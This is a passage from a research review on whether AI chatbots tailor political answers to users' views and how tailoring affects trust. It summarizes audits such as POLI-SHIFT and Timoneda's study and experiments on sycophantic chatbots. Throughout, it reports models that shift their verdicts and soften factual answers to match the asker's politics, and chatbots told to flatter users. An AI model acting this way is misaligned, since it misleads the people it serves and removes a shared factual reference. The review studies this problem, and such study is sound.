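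Newer models also change their answers with the user's stated politics. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues built POLI-SHIFT, a test covering ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. In one part, they put a short biography of the user before each survey question, using 2,700 biographies that combined different ideologies, races, genders, ages and levels of education. On a five-point scale, the answers for liberal and conservative users differed by 0.83 to 1.48 points in six open-weight models, which anyone can download. The gap was smaller in two closed models, at 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna.

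The other details in the biographies had small and mixed effects on the models' political answers. An assistant that remembers a user's age and degree, but nothing about their views, may therefore have little basis for tailoring its political answers. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues excluded a third closed model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, from this comparison because it gave usable answers to only 59 percent of the biography prompts. It more often failed to answer when the biography suggested a conservative, which is itself a difference between audiences.

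Models from 2024 already changed their answers with the asker. MIT researchers who studied answers about that year's US election found that statements such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic" tended to sway models to varying degrees, as Fortune (2025) reported.

Some of this may not be tailoring in the objectionable sense. A user who writes "as a conservative Republican, I want your view" may seem to be asking for a conservative view, and a model that gives one is following an instruction. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this almost certainly accounts for some of the effect, but they can't tell from their design how much.

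### When users reveal their politics in conversation

Timoneda avoided this problem by never having the user name a party or an ideology. The experiment consisted of 7,500 conversations with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and three open-weight models, from Google, Mistral and DeepSeek. In the abortion conversations, a scripted user explained their view over several messages before asking whether abortion should be legal. Two AI judges scored each answer that took a position from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

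GPT-5.5 almost always took a position. Its answers averaged 8.40 for strongly liberal users and 4.82 for strongly conservative ones, compared with 6.79 for users who had revealed nothing. It therefore told liberals that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases, while typically offering conservatives a compromise.

The other five systems declined to take a position in 76 to 100 percent of their answers, counting balanced answers as declining, as Timoneda does. Google's Gemma declined all 900 times. Claude took a position in 35 percent of its answers to strong conservatives but only 3 percent of its answers to everyone else. DeepSeek took a position about a quarter of the time, and when it did, its average ranged from 0.09 for strong conservatives to 8.21 at the liberal end, which is most of the scale. These averages leave out the refusals, so they describe what only a minority of DeepSeek's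 users would have heard.

Refusing to answer also doesn't make an assistant even-handed if it has already taken the user's side. In an exploratory analysis, Timoneda scored the replies the systems gave while users were still explaining their views. By the last of these replies, DeepSeek averaged 2.92 with strong conservatives and 6.91 with strong liberals, and Mistral averaged 3.65 and 8.26. Both then usually declined to answer the direct question. Auditing only the responses to that question would have made both systems seem more even-handed than they were in the full conversations.

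How much the answers changed depended as much on the topic as on the system. On climate change, scored on a scale where 10 stands for the scientific consensus, the answers that GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave to strong skeptics and strong believers differed by less than 0.2 points. Gemma kept to the consensus when it took a position, but it took one in only about half of its answers to skeptics, compared with at least 96 percent of its answers to others. Every system condemned Nazism just as firmly to a sympathizer as to a neutral user.

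Grok was the main exception on climate. It averaged 6.78 with strong skeptics and 8.35 with strong believers, and between a fifth and a third of its answers to skeptics sided with them outright. Timoneda interprets this as accommodation, but that can't be the whole explanation, because even strong believers got answers further from the consensus than users who had revealed nothing, with whom Grok averaged 9.64.

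None of these topics closely resembles the minimum wage, where there is plenty of evidence but economists dispute what it shows. The results suggest that assistants answer settled questions consistently and vary their answers most when the dispute is about values. Their answers could be consistent or vary with the asker on a question that combines disputed evidence with disputed values.

In *AI Pandering* (2026), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues tested more combative users. They had a DeepSeek model play people with five political outlooks, ranging from the populist right to the anti-establishment left, in conversations with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, elections and vaccines. The personas tried to persuade the chatbot of their views without stating their ideology. The chatbots moved toward the persona's initial view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations, and recommended different news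 sources to personas with different politics.

The personas on the left and right made different arguments, so the chatbots may have been responding to those arguments as well as to the personas' politics. Personas with a confrontational tone almost never gave ground and got the most agreement, which suggests that pressure played a part. But few real users are as clear and consistent as these personas, and Bisbee and colleagues say their estimates are better read as an upper limit for ordinary conversations.

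### Whether the facts change too

After each conversation, Bisbee and colleagues asked the chatbot factual questions in the same session, including whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 US presidential election. ChatGPT gave a plain "no" to more than 85 percent of the centrist and liberal personas, but to only 60 to 70 percent of the far-right ones. Grok's figures ranged from about 75 percent for liberals down to 65 percent. The remaining answers typically acknowledged "concerns" or "allegations" before reporting that investigators had found no evidence.

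The chatbots made the same claim to both sides but made it sound less certain to the people least likely to believe it. ChatGPT's answers showed no such pattern on the cause of global warming and the safety of vaccines, and Grok's showed little. Bisbee and colleagues suggest that the election question leaves more room for hedging, while an evasive answer about vaccines could count as medical misinformation, which both companies have strong reasons to avoid.

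The accuracy of an assistant's answers can also vary between groups that aren't defined by party. Research at MIT found that leading models were less accurate for users with weaker English, less formal education or origins outside the United States, according to MIT News' *Study: AI chatbots provide less-accurate information to vulnerable users*. An audit of political stance would probably miss this. In POLI-SHIFT, for example, a user's education barely changed which side a model took, but that result doesn't show whether the model's facts were right.

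ConsistencyAI, a benchmark by Banyas and colleagues, compares the facts that different personas get. Its similarity scores can show that two people got different answers, but not that either was worse informed.

### Wording and language

People on opposite sides of an issue tend to use different words for it, so an assistant may also answer them differently because of their wording. In another part of POLI-SHIFT, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues put each question in both sides' vocabulary and counted how often the wording made a model switch sides. This happened in 16.9 percent of pairs for seven open-weight models and 4.2 percent for three closed ones.

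Both figures are averages of two formats. In multiple choice, the open-weight models reversed in 24.0 percent of pairs and the closed ones in 7.3 percent. In free text, the rates were 9.8 and 1.2 percent. Nearly all the closed models' multiple-choice reversals came from GPT-6 Luna, which reversed in 20.9 percent of pairs, while the other two did so in less than 1 percent. The open-weight models' free-text rate ranged from 7.8 to 20.5 percent, depending on which of the three AI judges was used alone.

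A reversal of this kind isn't tailoring in the strict sense, because a liberal and a conservative would presumably get the same answer if they typed the same words, though they seldom do. If one group usually asks about "illegal immigrants" and the other about "undocumented migrants", they will get somewhat different answers, even if the assistant has no information about the user beyond the question.

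Differences between languages could be larger, but the evidence is thin and mostly concerns older systems. Timoneda cites an earlier finding by Walker and Timoneda that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave significantly different answers on abortion in Polish than in Swedish. Google's chatbot was far more likely to refuse a question about Putin in Russian than in English. Neither result proves that the system was guessing at the asker's views, because a model's training texts and search results also change with the language. The newer audits add little evidence on this. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found only small differences between their three countries, but they tested only in English.

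### Real accounts before the midterms

The audits described so far all used invented users. The Center for Information Technology Policy compared ChatGPT's answers with memory on and off, using the accounts of 160 real users and whatever their past conversations had left in memory. Some of the election questions asked where the Senate candidates stood on an issue, or how tariffs had affected the country. Others asked for advice, such as whom to vote for in Texas if the cost of living matters most. Participants had told the researchers their politics separately, and the researchers never shared this with ChatGPT.

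With memory on, answers moved toward the participant's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. That is about 0.08 points on the center's scale from −3 to +3, since the center reports that 0.12 standard deviations is roughly 0.1 points. Memory affected slant most on questions about news. These figures are preliminary.

The judges found only 2 open endorsements in 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. Answers with memory on and off seem to have differed mainly in what they emphasized, since the Center for Information Technology Policy found no substantial differences in tone or sources. Answers with memory on were, however, 3 percent shorter and cited government websites slightly less often, according to a passage from the center quoted by Nieman Lab.

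Individual answers sometimes changed much more than the average. When a Republican who cared most about drug prices asked whom to support in Ohio's Senate race, the answer scored −1.5 with memory off and 0 with memory on. When a Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy asked about the Michigan race, the answer scored 0 with memory off. With memory on, it recommended the Democratic candidate and scored −3. Chance could account for some of the change in any single case. But an average change of 0.08 could mean that every answer shifts slightly or that one in twenty shifts by 1.6 points, and the second would matter more to the people who got those answers.

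The average may also understate how much ChatGPT tailors its answers, because it measures only movement toward the user's actual party. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) points out that a model's picture of its user often follows stereotypes. If ChatGPT mistook a Republican for a Democrat and adjusted its answer accordingly, the audit would record a shift in the wrong direction, which would offset a shift based on a correct guess about another user.

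### Why the sizes differ so much

To make the audits easier to compare, the table gives each result as the gap between answers to left-leaning and right-leaning askers, as a share of the full scale. For the Princeton center's audit, this means doubling the shift of 0.08, because answers to Democrats and Republicans move in opposite directions, and dividing by six, the length of the scale from −3 to +3. The scales measure different things, so only large differences in the table mean much.

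| Audit | What the model had to go on | Form of answer | Gap between left and right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Törnberg and Schimmel, 500 Pew questions | A sentence stating the asker's party and ideology | One letter | About 16% |
| Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, ten topics | A biography stating the user's ideology | Multiple choice | 15% to 37%, depending on the model |
| Timoneda, GPT-5.5 on abortion | Several messages giving the user's view of abortion | Free text | 36% |
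| Timoneda, GPT-5.5 on climate change | Several messages giving the user's view of climate change | Free text | Less than 1% |
| Center for Information Technology Policy, election questions | Whatever ChatGPT had remembered | Free text | About 3% |

Part of the difference is that some users declared their politics while others left the model to infer it. When Törnberg and Schimmel's asker claimed only to be a researcher at a conservative think tank, the models moved in the same direction but not as far. But GPT-5.5 varied its abortion answers greatly for users who never named a party but had given a clear opinion on the question they went on to ask.

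How closely the cue relates to the question therefore seems to matter more than whether the user labels it. After the abortion questions, Timoneda's users asked about gun control, which they hadn't mentioned before. Only Grok's answers on guns followed the user's views on abortion, although all six systems could correctly identify the user's general politics. Memory in a real account will often contain nothing as relevant as a stated opinion on the Ohio Senate race. Someone who uses ChatGPT for recipes and spreadsheets may have given it no political information, and such users pull the average toward zero.

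The answer format also affects how much a model's answers change. A model that must pick one letter can't give a mixed answer, so a slight shift in its leaning can reverse its answer. This fits the lower rate of reversals in free text. Bisbee and colleagues likewise found less pandering in open answers about facts than in numerical answers from 0 to 100. But free text isn't always steadier. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues built a political assumption into the question, eight of the ten models moved further in free text than in multiple choice. In a longer answer, a model can adopt the assumption and build on it.

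Most of the audits tested models outside the products people use. Törnberg and Schimmel gave the models no standing instructions, and Timoneda used the developers' programming interfaces or ran the models locally. ChatGPT adds OpenAI's instructions and can search the web, which may make its answers vary less between users. The Center for Information Technology Policy gives this as a reason for testing real accounts. But its questions were also different. An answer about what happened at a rally depends mostly on news reports, while Törnberg and Schimmel asked models for their own view. None of these audits put the same questions and cues to both a bare model and a finished product, so they can't show how much of the difference in results comes from the product.

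Törnberg and Schimmel add another explanation, that models guess they are talking to a researcher. They gave the models questions with no introduction and asked them to describe who was asking. In 94 percent of 353 descriptions, the models named a researcher, pollster or someone similar, usually because of the multiple-choice format. The models also expected this person to want the Democratic answer 75 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for a declared progressive and 19 percent for a declared conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that an ordinary audit partly measures how a model adapts its answers to the auditor.

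This guess may have little effect. A model asked what someone wants to hear may report the answer it was going to give anyway. When the models rated the imagined researcher's ideology from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), the average was 3.9, almost in the middle. When the asker claimed to be a retiree or an ordinary American, the answers moved only about 0.03 further from Democrats' answers, compared with 0.47 on the same questions when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican.

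A model's guess about an asker who gives no introduction matters most for measuring the model's usual lean, because that requires a neutral asker as a baseline. A tester can measure audience consistency without one by comparing the answers given to a declared liberal and a declared conservative. The gap between those answers is large whatever the guess is.

### Which results apply to ordinary use

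The Princeton audit is the best guide to what happens when someone opens ChatGPT and asks a single election question, and it suggests that memory makes little difference on average. The earlier model of mirroring gives a rough idea of how much this difference weakens the evidence users get from ChatGPT's agreement. Suppose ChatGPT usually ignored the user's politics but occasionally gave the most extreme answer for their side. It would have to do this about 3 percent of the time to produce a shift of 0.08. If its own judgment were right 90 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions, the likelihood ratio of its agreement would fall from 9 to about 7, a much smaller loss than if it mirrored users half the time.

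That estimate covers only the effect of memory. Political scientists chose the audit's questions, so it did not measure any effect of users' own wording. The comparison also can't detect any effect of the user's name or rough location, because the model can often see them in both conditions.

Timoneda's results are a better guide to what happens when people discuss an issue before asking about it. They suggest that after several messages about abortion, a user could get a very different answer from GPT-5.5 than someone with opposing views would, or get no verdict from Gemma whatever their views. Evidence from real use gives some support to the idea that longer exchanges matter. In the MIT and Penn State study of 38 people, stored details could make a chatbot more agreeable during long conversations, according to Penn State.

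Törnberg and Schimmel's result applies most directly to people who state their politics and demand a one-letter answer, which is probably rare. It is mainly useful for showing how far models' answers can move when the cue is strong and the model cannot hedge. Users do sometimes state their politics, and a standing instruction or memory entry may repeat the statement in every later conversation, but they normally get paragraphs in reply.

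Larger studies of real elections are under way. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that an MIT team that monitored chatbots during the 2026 campaign told the New York Times it was too early to draw definitive conclusions about bias or accuracy. The most useful addition would be a study of people who have discussed politics with an assistant for months on their own accounts and who ask questions in their own words. Such users give the assistant strong cues, like those in the simulated audits, while using the finished product with its memory and search tools. We can learn little about them from an average over all 160 accounts.

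## Whether people trust a consistent assistant more

An assistant that gives everyone the same answer may deserve more trust but not get it. Most experiments suggest that people trust an assistant more when it agrees with them. But the participants saw only their own conversations, so the results don't show how people would react if they knew what the assistant was telling others.

### Agreeable chatbots seem unbiased

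*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o, according to Hedrih's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (2026). Three groups discussed gun control, one with a chatbot told to validate their views, one with a chatbot told to question them, and one with a chatbot given no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal health care.

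Agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable ones did the reverse. People preferred the agreeable chatbots and saw them as unbiased, but saw the disagreeable ones as highly biased. In the third experiment, which separated facts from validation, one-sided facts caused most of the change in attitudes, while validation made the conversations more enjoyable. An assistant that stopped validating users but kept choosing facts to suit them could therefore still push people with opposing views further apart.

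Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found a similar preference in advice about personal conflicts. In one of their three experiments, 800 people discussed a real quarrel with a version of GPT-4o that treated their behavior as either justified or unjustified. People whose chatbot took their side rated its competence 8 percent higher and its integrity 9 percent higher, and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again.

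In the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, many participants called the agreeable chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest". People mentioned objectivity about as often when the chatbot took their side as when it told them they were wrong, so their sense that it was objective was almost no guide to whether it was flattering them. In another of the preprint's experiments, flattery affected people more when they thought their adviser was more objective.

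None of these comparisons included a consistent assistant. A chatbot that questions everyone's view argues against gun control with supporters and for it with opponents, so it tailors its answers as much as one that flatters everybody. Cheng and colleagues' critical chatbot would have told both people in a quarrel that they were in the wrong. A consistent assistant would agree with some askers and disagree with others. These experiments suggest that it would lose some trust among the people it contradicts, but they don't show how its overall rating would compare with a flattering one's.

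### Assistants that hold their position

Sun and Wang came closer to testing consistency in *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2026). They had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with GPT-4o. The consistent version gave both advantages and drawbacks throughout. The adaptive version began with a balanced overview, asked for the participant's opinion, and from then on gave only points that supported it. Each version came in a complimentary and a neutral tone.

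Participants rated how authentic the chatbot seemed on a seven-point scale, partly by judging whether it was pretending in order to please them. When it paid compliments, they rated the consistent version as more authentic than the adaptive one (4.03 against 3.55), but when its tone was neutral, they rated the adaptive version as more authentic (4.09 against 3.71). They also tended to trust the version that seemed more authentic. Agreement combined with praise apparently made people suspicious, while the same agreement in a neutral tone seemed sincere. This is a bad sign for audience consistency, since an assistant can tailor its choice of facts without praising anyone.

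The evidence for this pattern is modest. The reversal between the two tones is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.033), but the standard errors are large enough that either gap on its own could be. Participants also barely noticed the tailoring. When asked how much the chatbot had adjusted its opinions to theirs, they rated the adaptive version 4.58 out of 7 and the consistent one 4.01.

An assistant may also lose trust by keeping its position when users disagree. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss social media moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" version was told to judge claims on their merits and to keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason to change it. Participants gave it 3.73 out of 5 for trust, compared with 4.26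 for the unmodified model. They also found it less respectful and less satisfying to talk to.

In separate tests, the objective version was right 81.9 percent of the time after repeated pressure from a simulated user who supported a wrong answer, compared with 59.6 percent for the unmodified model. But participants had little chance to see this difference, because they were discussing matters of opinion. The objective version also differed in tone, so they may have disliked how it disagreed rather than the disagreement itself.

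Participants trusted two versions of the model that were told to be sycophantic no more than the unmodified one, which was already quite agreeable. With only about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed a small difference. Still, the result suggests that a developer could remove some flattery without losing much trust.

What people want from an assistant probably also depends on why they are using it. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people discussed a personal problem with three unlabeled chatbots, one agreeable, one neutral and one challenging. Asked which they would most want to continue with, 54.6 percent chose the agreeable one, typically because it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most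 objective advice. Someone who wants to settle an argument may care more about objectivity than someone who wants support.

Declaring a political leaning also creates expectations about what an assistant will say. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), people trusted AI less after a chatbot identified with their own side disagreed with them than after one agreed. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison. If the result holds up, a conservative assistant could lose its users' trust by honestly reporting evidence unwelcome to conservatives.

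### Answers that both parties see as neutral

The best evidence that people want something other than agreement comes from Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall. They put 30 political questions to 24 models and asked Americans to judge the answers (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, 2025). The 10,007 participants compared answers in pairs and made 180,126 judgments (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models' answers leaned left. Participants perceived four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's, though both companies have since replaced those models.

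The researchers then instructed models to take a neutral stance. On the death penalty, for example, a Google model wrote that Americans disagree and gave strong arguments for both sides. Participants found these answers less biased and better, and were more likely to trust them. Perceived bias fell most among Republicans, who also said they were somewhat more interested in using the models.

In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher marks for quality to answers rated as unslanted than to answers rated as slanted toward either party. Hall concludes that Americans on the whole don't want a sycophantic AI that repeats their political views.

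This seems to contradict the experiments on agreeable chatbots, perhaps because the participants had different tasks. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's participants judged answers to general questions and could compare one answer with another, while Rathje and colleagues' participants discussed their own opinions with a single chatbot. People may be better at recognizing a slanted answer when it doesn't flatter them.

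The link between quality and perceived neutrality is also hard to interpret. Rathje and colleagues found that people consider a chatbot unbiased when it agrees with them, so participants may have called some answers unslanted because they matched their own views. The neutral instruction avoids this problem because it changed the answers themselves. But the study compared neutral answers with the models' usual ones, which most participants thought leaned left. Conservatives were in effect comparing a neutral answer with a liberal one, and the study didn't test whether they would have trusted a conservative answer more. Hall leaves the effects of personalization to future research.

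The study therefore supports the narrower conclusion that when an assistant gives everyone the same answer on a question of values, people in both parties will probably trust a neutral answer more than a slanted one. This may not hold for questions of fact. Hall warns that people can see a correct answer as biased, and that on some questions accuracy should come before the appearance of neutrality.

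### What a single user cannot see

Batista and Griffiths give an example of two people with opposite hunches. One asks a chatbot whether movies are getting longer, and the other asks whether they are getting shorter. Each is likely to get an encouraging reply and has no obvious reason to distrust it. Only someone who saw both replies would realize that at least one must be wrong.

In the earlier model of mirroring, two opponents get the same verdict with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the chance that the assistant mirrors each of them. The average share of askers who hear their own view is

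(1 + *s*)/2,

because an assistant that never mirrors agrees with exactly one of the two, and one that always mirrors agrees with both. At *s* = 0.5, three-quarters of askers hear what they already believed, but only half of all pairs get an answer they could both cite. If people trust an assistant more when it agrees with them, then every increase in *s* raises its average rating and makes it less useful as a common source.

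Naveed and Fain's results include a real case of this. They also tested their four versions of the model on 1,591 personal conflicts, each described once from each side. The most sycophantic version told both parties that they were not at fault in 63 percent of the conflicts, compared with 25 percent for the unmodified model and 19 percent for the objective version. The people who discussed policy with the most sycophantic version had no way of knowing how it treated people on the other side, and they didn't trust it significantly less than others trusted the unmodified model.

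Users' ratings are therefore poor evidence that an assistant is trustworthy. They can also discourage developers from making assistants consistent, because users notice when an assistant disagrees with them but can't see that it gives their opponents the same answer. Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will fix sycophancy, and they call for outside accountability.

### The missing experiment

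No published experiment appears to have shown people what the same assistant told others and measured how their trust changed. The closest evidence from ordinary use is in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026), which draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some users had tested the chatbot by pretending to be a different person. Others noticed that its position changed with the way they phrased a question, and said they had lost trust in it. But people who complain about flattery on a forum are probably more suspicious than most users.

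In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Some of them saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner reduced their trust in the chatbot by between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations, but it did not reliably make them less sure that they were in the right or more willing to repair the relationship.

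Warnings seem to work better when the chatbot argues against the user. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a chatbot was less able to talk people out of misconceptions after a message described it as biased against their party. A general warning also gave people some protection in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), where the chatbot was trying to change their attitudes. People may find it easier to discount an assistant that opposes them than one that flatters them. The first result also shows that losing trust can do harm, since the chatbot was correcting mistakes.

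Seeing an opponent's answer might have a stronger effect than a general warning, because it would be direct evidence of the assistant's behavior. Cheng and colleagues suggest in a preprint that preferences may shift once sycophancy becomes visible, just as people stop trusting a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere. But the warning-label paper cites research in which flattery kept influencing people who had recognized it as insincere.

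A direct test would pair people who disagree and have them ask an assistant the same question in the same words. In half the pairs, the assistant would give both people the same verdict. In the other half, it would agree with each person. In half the pairs of each kind, the two people would then see each other's answers. Comparing the four groups would separate the effect of discovering tailoring from the effect of reading a second answer. Researchers would need to analyze the people the consistent assistant agreed with separately from those it disagreed with, since the two groups would probably start with different levels of trust.

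Participants might mistake chance variation for tailoring, so another group should see two answers that the assistant gave to the same person. If harmless variation reduced trust as much as opposite verdicts did, publishing an assistant's answers could reduce trust in a consistent assistant too.

The experiment would have to measure people's confidence in the answer as well as their stated trust. The benchmark is the mirroring model, in which an asker's confidence rises from 60 to 93 percent when an assistant they believe to be impartial agrees with them. Their confidence should return to 60 percent if they learn that the assistant also agreed with their opponent, and stay at 93 percent if it gave their opponent the same verdict. A participant who called the tailored assistant untrustworthy but remained 93 percent confident would repeat the pattern in the warning-label experiment.

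Researchers would also need to ask participants whether they would let the assistant settle a dispute with their opponent, and whether they would expect the opponent to accept its verdict. Both sides have to answer, because an assistant that only one side accepts can't serve as a shared reference point. Some of the questions put to the assistants should have known answers, so researchers can check whether trust moved toward the more accurate one. A follow-up some weeks later could record which assistant participants chose for their own questions and which they chose for settling an argument, since they might well want an agreeable assistant for themselves and a consistent one for arguments.

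Such an experiment would have to be large. Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 700 people per group to detect a difference of 0.15 standard deviations between two groups. Testing whether disclosure affects trust differently in the two kinds of assistant means comparing two differences, which doubles the number needed in each group. The four main groups would therefore need about 5,600 people in total, a little over half the number in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study.

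## Whether assistants work as a shared reference in practice

Like Matthews, several writers expect language models to make people's pictures of the world more alike. Matthews calls such a medium "converging" and contrasts it with "diverging" ones, such as social media today and the printing press in sixteenth-century Europe. Matthews counts language models as converging because they are central systems that behave much the same way for everyone until a user gives them context.

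The philosopher Dan Williams made a similar prediction in March 2026, quoted in Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (2026). He argues that social media moved influence from experts to the public, while language models are "a technocratising force" that moves it back. People often find experts condescending, and a chatbot can pass on expert opinion without making them feel talked down to. According to *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a post on the blog From Arse to Elbow, Williams concedes that sycophancy and personalization introduce real biases but still expects chatbots to be more reliable than most of the sources people would otherwise use.

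The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* stresses that few companies produce the leading models and that their training data and staff overlap heavily. It concedes that billions of people could use the same few models for opposite purposes, but replies that varied output isn't the same as decentralized production. That is true, but whether assistants work as a shared reference depends on their output rather than on how many companies produce them.

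Matthews's own main doubt is sycophancy. Matthews suspects it causes serious divergence only for a minority of users who have given a model a lot of context, but is not certain. The audits of private chats suggest much less context can be enough, since GPT-5.5 gave liberals and conservatives very different answers on abortion after a few messages.

### Simulated users and real ones

In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, published in March 2026, John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times tried to measure convergence. Chatbots and simulated users discussed 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large US survey. Half of these users had a persona based on real Americans' beliefs and half had no political background, according to Hvylya's *Grok nudges right, GPT nudges left*. Grok nudged conversations toward the center-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek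 nudged them toward the center-left. On average, all four drew hardliners on both sides toward the middle, even when the chatbots had information about the user's politics.

This test calculated opinion changes for simulated users and did not measure them in real people. James Rosen-Birch, an organizational scientist writing in UnHerd (2026), explains that Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's final opinion as a weighted average of the user's starting position (80 percent) and the chatbot's reply (20 percent). To support this weighting, Burn-Murdoch cited research on models instructed to persuade people, but Rosen-Birch says that research doesn't justify a fixed 20 percent.

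If that description is right, the method makes convergence very likely. Suppose two users start at 2 and 8 on a ten-point scale. If the chatbot answers 5 to both, they end at 2.6 and 7.4. If it agrees exactly with each user, they stay at 2 and 8. They can move apart only if the chatbot takes a more extreme position than they do. Under this method, plain agreement therefore has no effect on users' positions, although Rathje and colleagues found that agreeable chatbots made real people's attitudes more extreme.

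Other critics doubt that convergence would be good. From Arse to Elbow objects that moving people toward the center marginalizes unusual opinions, some of which may turn out to be right. The blog also reports that the survey questions emphasized the differences between the parties, so that the "far left" of Burn-Murdoch's scale was roughly Barack Obama's position. Ghosh and colleagues warn of "manufactured consensus", in which a chatbot's biases and flattery shape users' opinions without their noticing.

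In *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, Brady and Finkel expect any convergence to fade. They argue that much of the encouraging evidence comes from chatbots that researchers designed to challenge people, while a company that sells advertising has reason to keep people talking. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. It says the ads don't influence answers, but Brady and Finkel worry that the business model will affect how the company designs its product.

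An experiment with real people gives the convergence claim better support. In Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a pool of 30 that included investing money, sharing it with a stranger and supporting a public policy. Participants said which way they were leaning, either talked to a chatbot or didn't, and then decided. The chatbot was sycophantic, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the participant's leaning.

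Even so, the conversations brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chat. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 percent had predicted that the chatbot would drive choices apart. A version told to be more sycophantic had a much smaller effect, and its users' choices didn't differ significantly from those of people who had no chat. The conversations probably narrowed the gap because even lopsided replies contained useful information that people had overlooked. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot made people somewhat more accurate.

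Opinions can therefore converge without consistency across audiences. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot gave different arguments to people with different leanings, and those people's choices still moved closer together. But they didn't gain a common source, because neither side saw the other's arguments. Few of the tasks in that study were political. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, standard chatbots had no significant effect on attitudes to polarized issues.

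*DeliberationBench* (2026) compared conversations with six models to deliberative polls, in which a representative group of citizens studies an issue and discusses it before answering survey questions. About 44 percent of participants said the conversation had changed their views on US political issues. The shifts resembled those in the polls, including within each party. This suggests the models changed people's views in broadly the way discussion does, but it doesn't show that opponents would accept a model's answer as the basis for an argument.

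### Grok and Perplexity as referees

Since March 2025, X users have been able to bring Grok into any thread by tagging it. *@GrokSet* (2026), a study of these exchanges, found that people often call on Grok as an authority to settle polarizing debates. Perplexity runs a similar account on X.

For *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests that users sent to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity. Supporters of both parties were more likely to request checks on posts by Republicans than on posts by Democrats, and both bots rated Republicans' posts inaccurate more often.

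When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6 percent of the time. In 13.6 percent of cases, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false, so someone who disliked one bot's verdict could have got the opposite verdict from the other.

In a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers 54.5 percent of the time and Perplexity 57.7 percent. The fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64 percent of the time, so even a bot that matched one of them perfectly would often have contradicted another. Versions of Grok accessed through its API did better and weren't significantly worse than the professionals. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

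Renault and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading the bots' fact-checks made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. Democrats and Republicans reacted differently when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, but disclosing Perplexity's name didn't divide them this way. An assistant's reputation can therefore make it less useful as a common source, even if it gives everyone the same text.

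A political leaning doesn't always have this effect. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checking bot and tested them on 705 people. When participants could choose, 89 percent of liberals picked the left-leaning bot and 64 percent of conservatives the right-leaning one. But when everyone had to use both, correct verdicts raised trust in true headlines by an average of 0.93 points on a five-point scale and lowered trust in false ones by 0.78. The bot's politics made little difference, except that people gained less trust in a true headline unwelcome to their side when the bot confirming it was politically distant from them.

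These bots had no famous owner, and participants learned about them only through a list of news outlets that each would consult. That may explain why their politics mattered less than Grok's name. Both bots also had to consult established fact-checkers where possible, so they usually reached the correct verdict despite their different leanings. People tended to follow a bot even when it was wrong, and their trust in true headlines fell by 0.96 points after a bot called them false. The experiment measured whether a verdict changed one reader's mind, not whether two opponents would let the bot settle their dispute.

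### A public reply and a private chat

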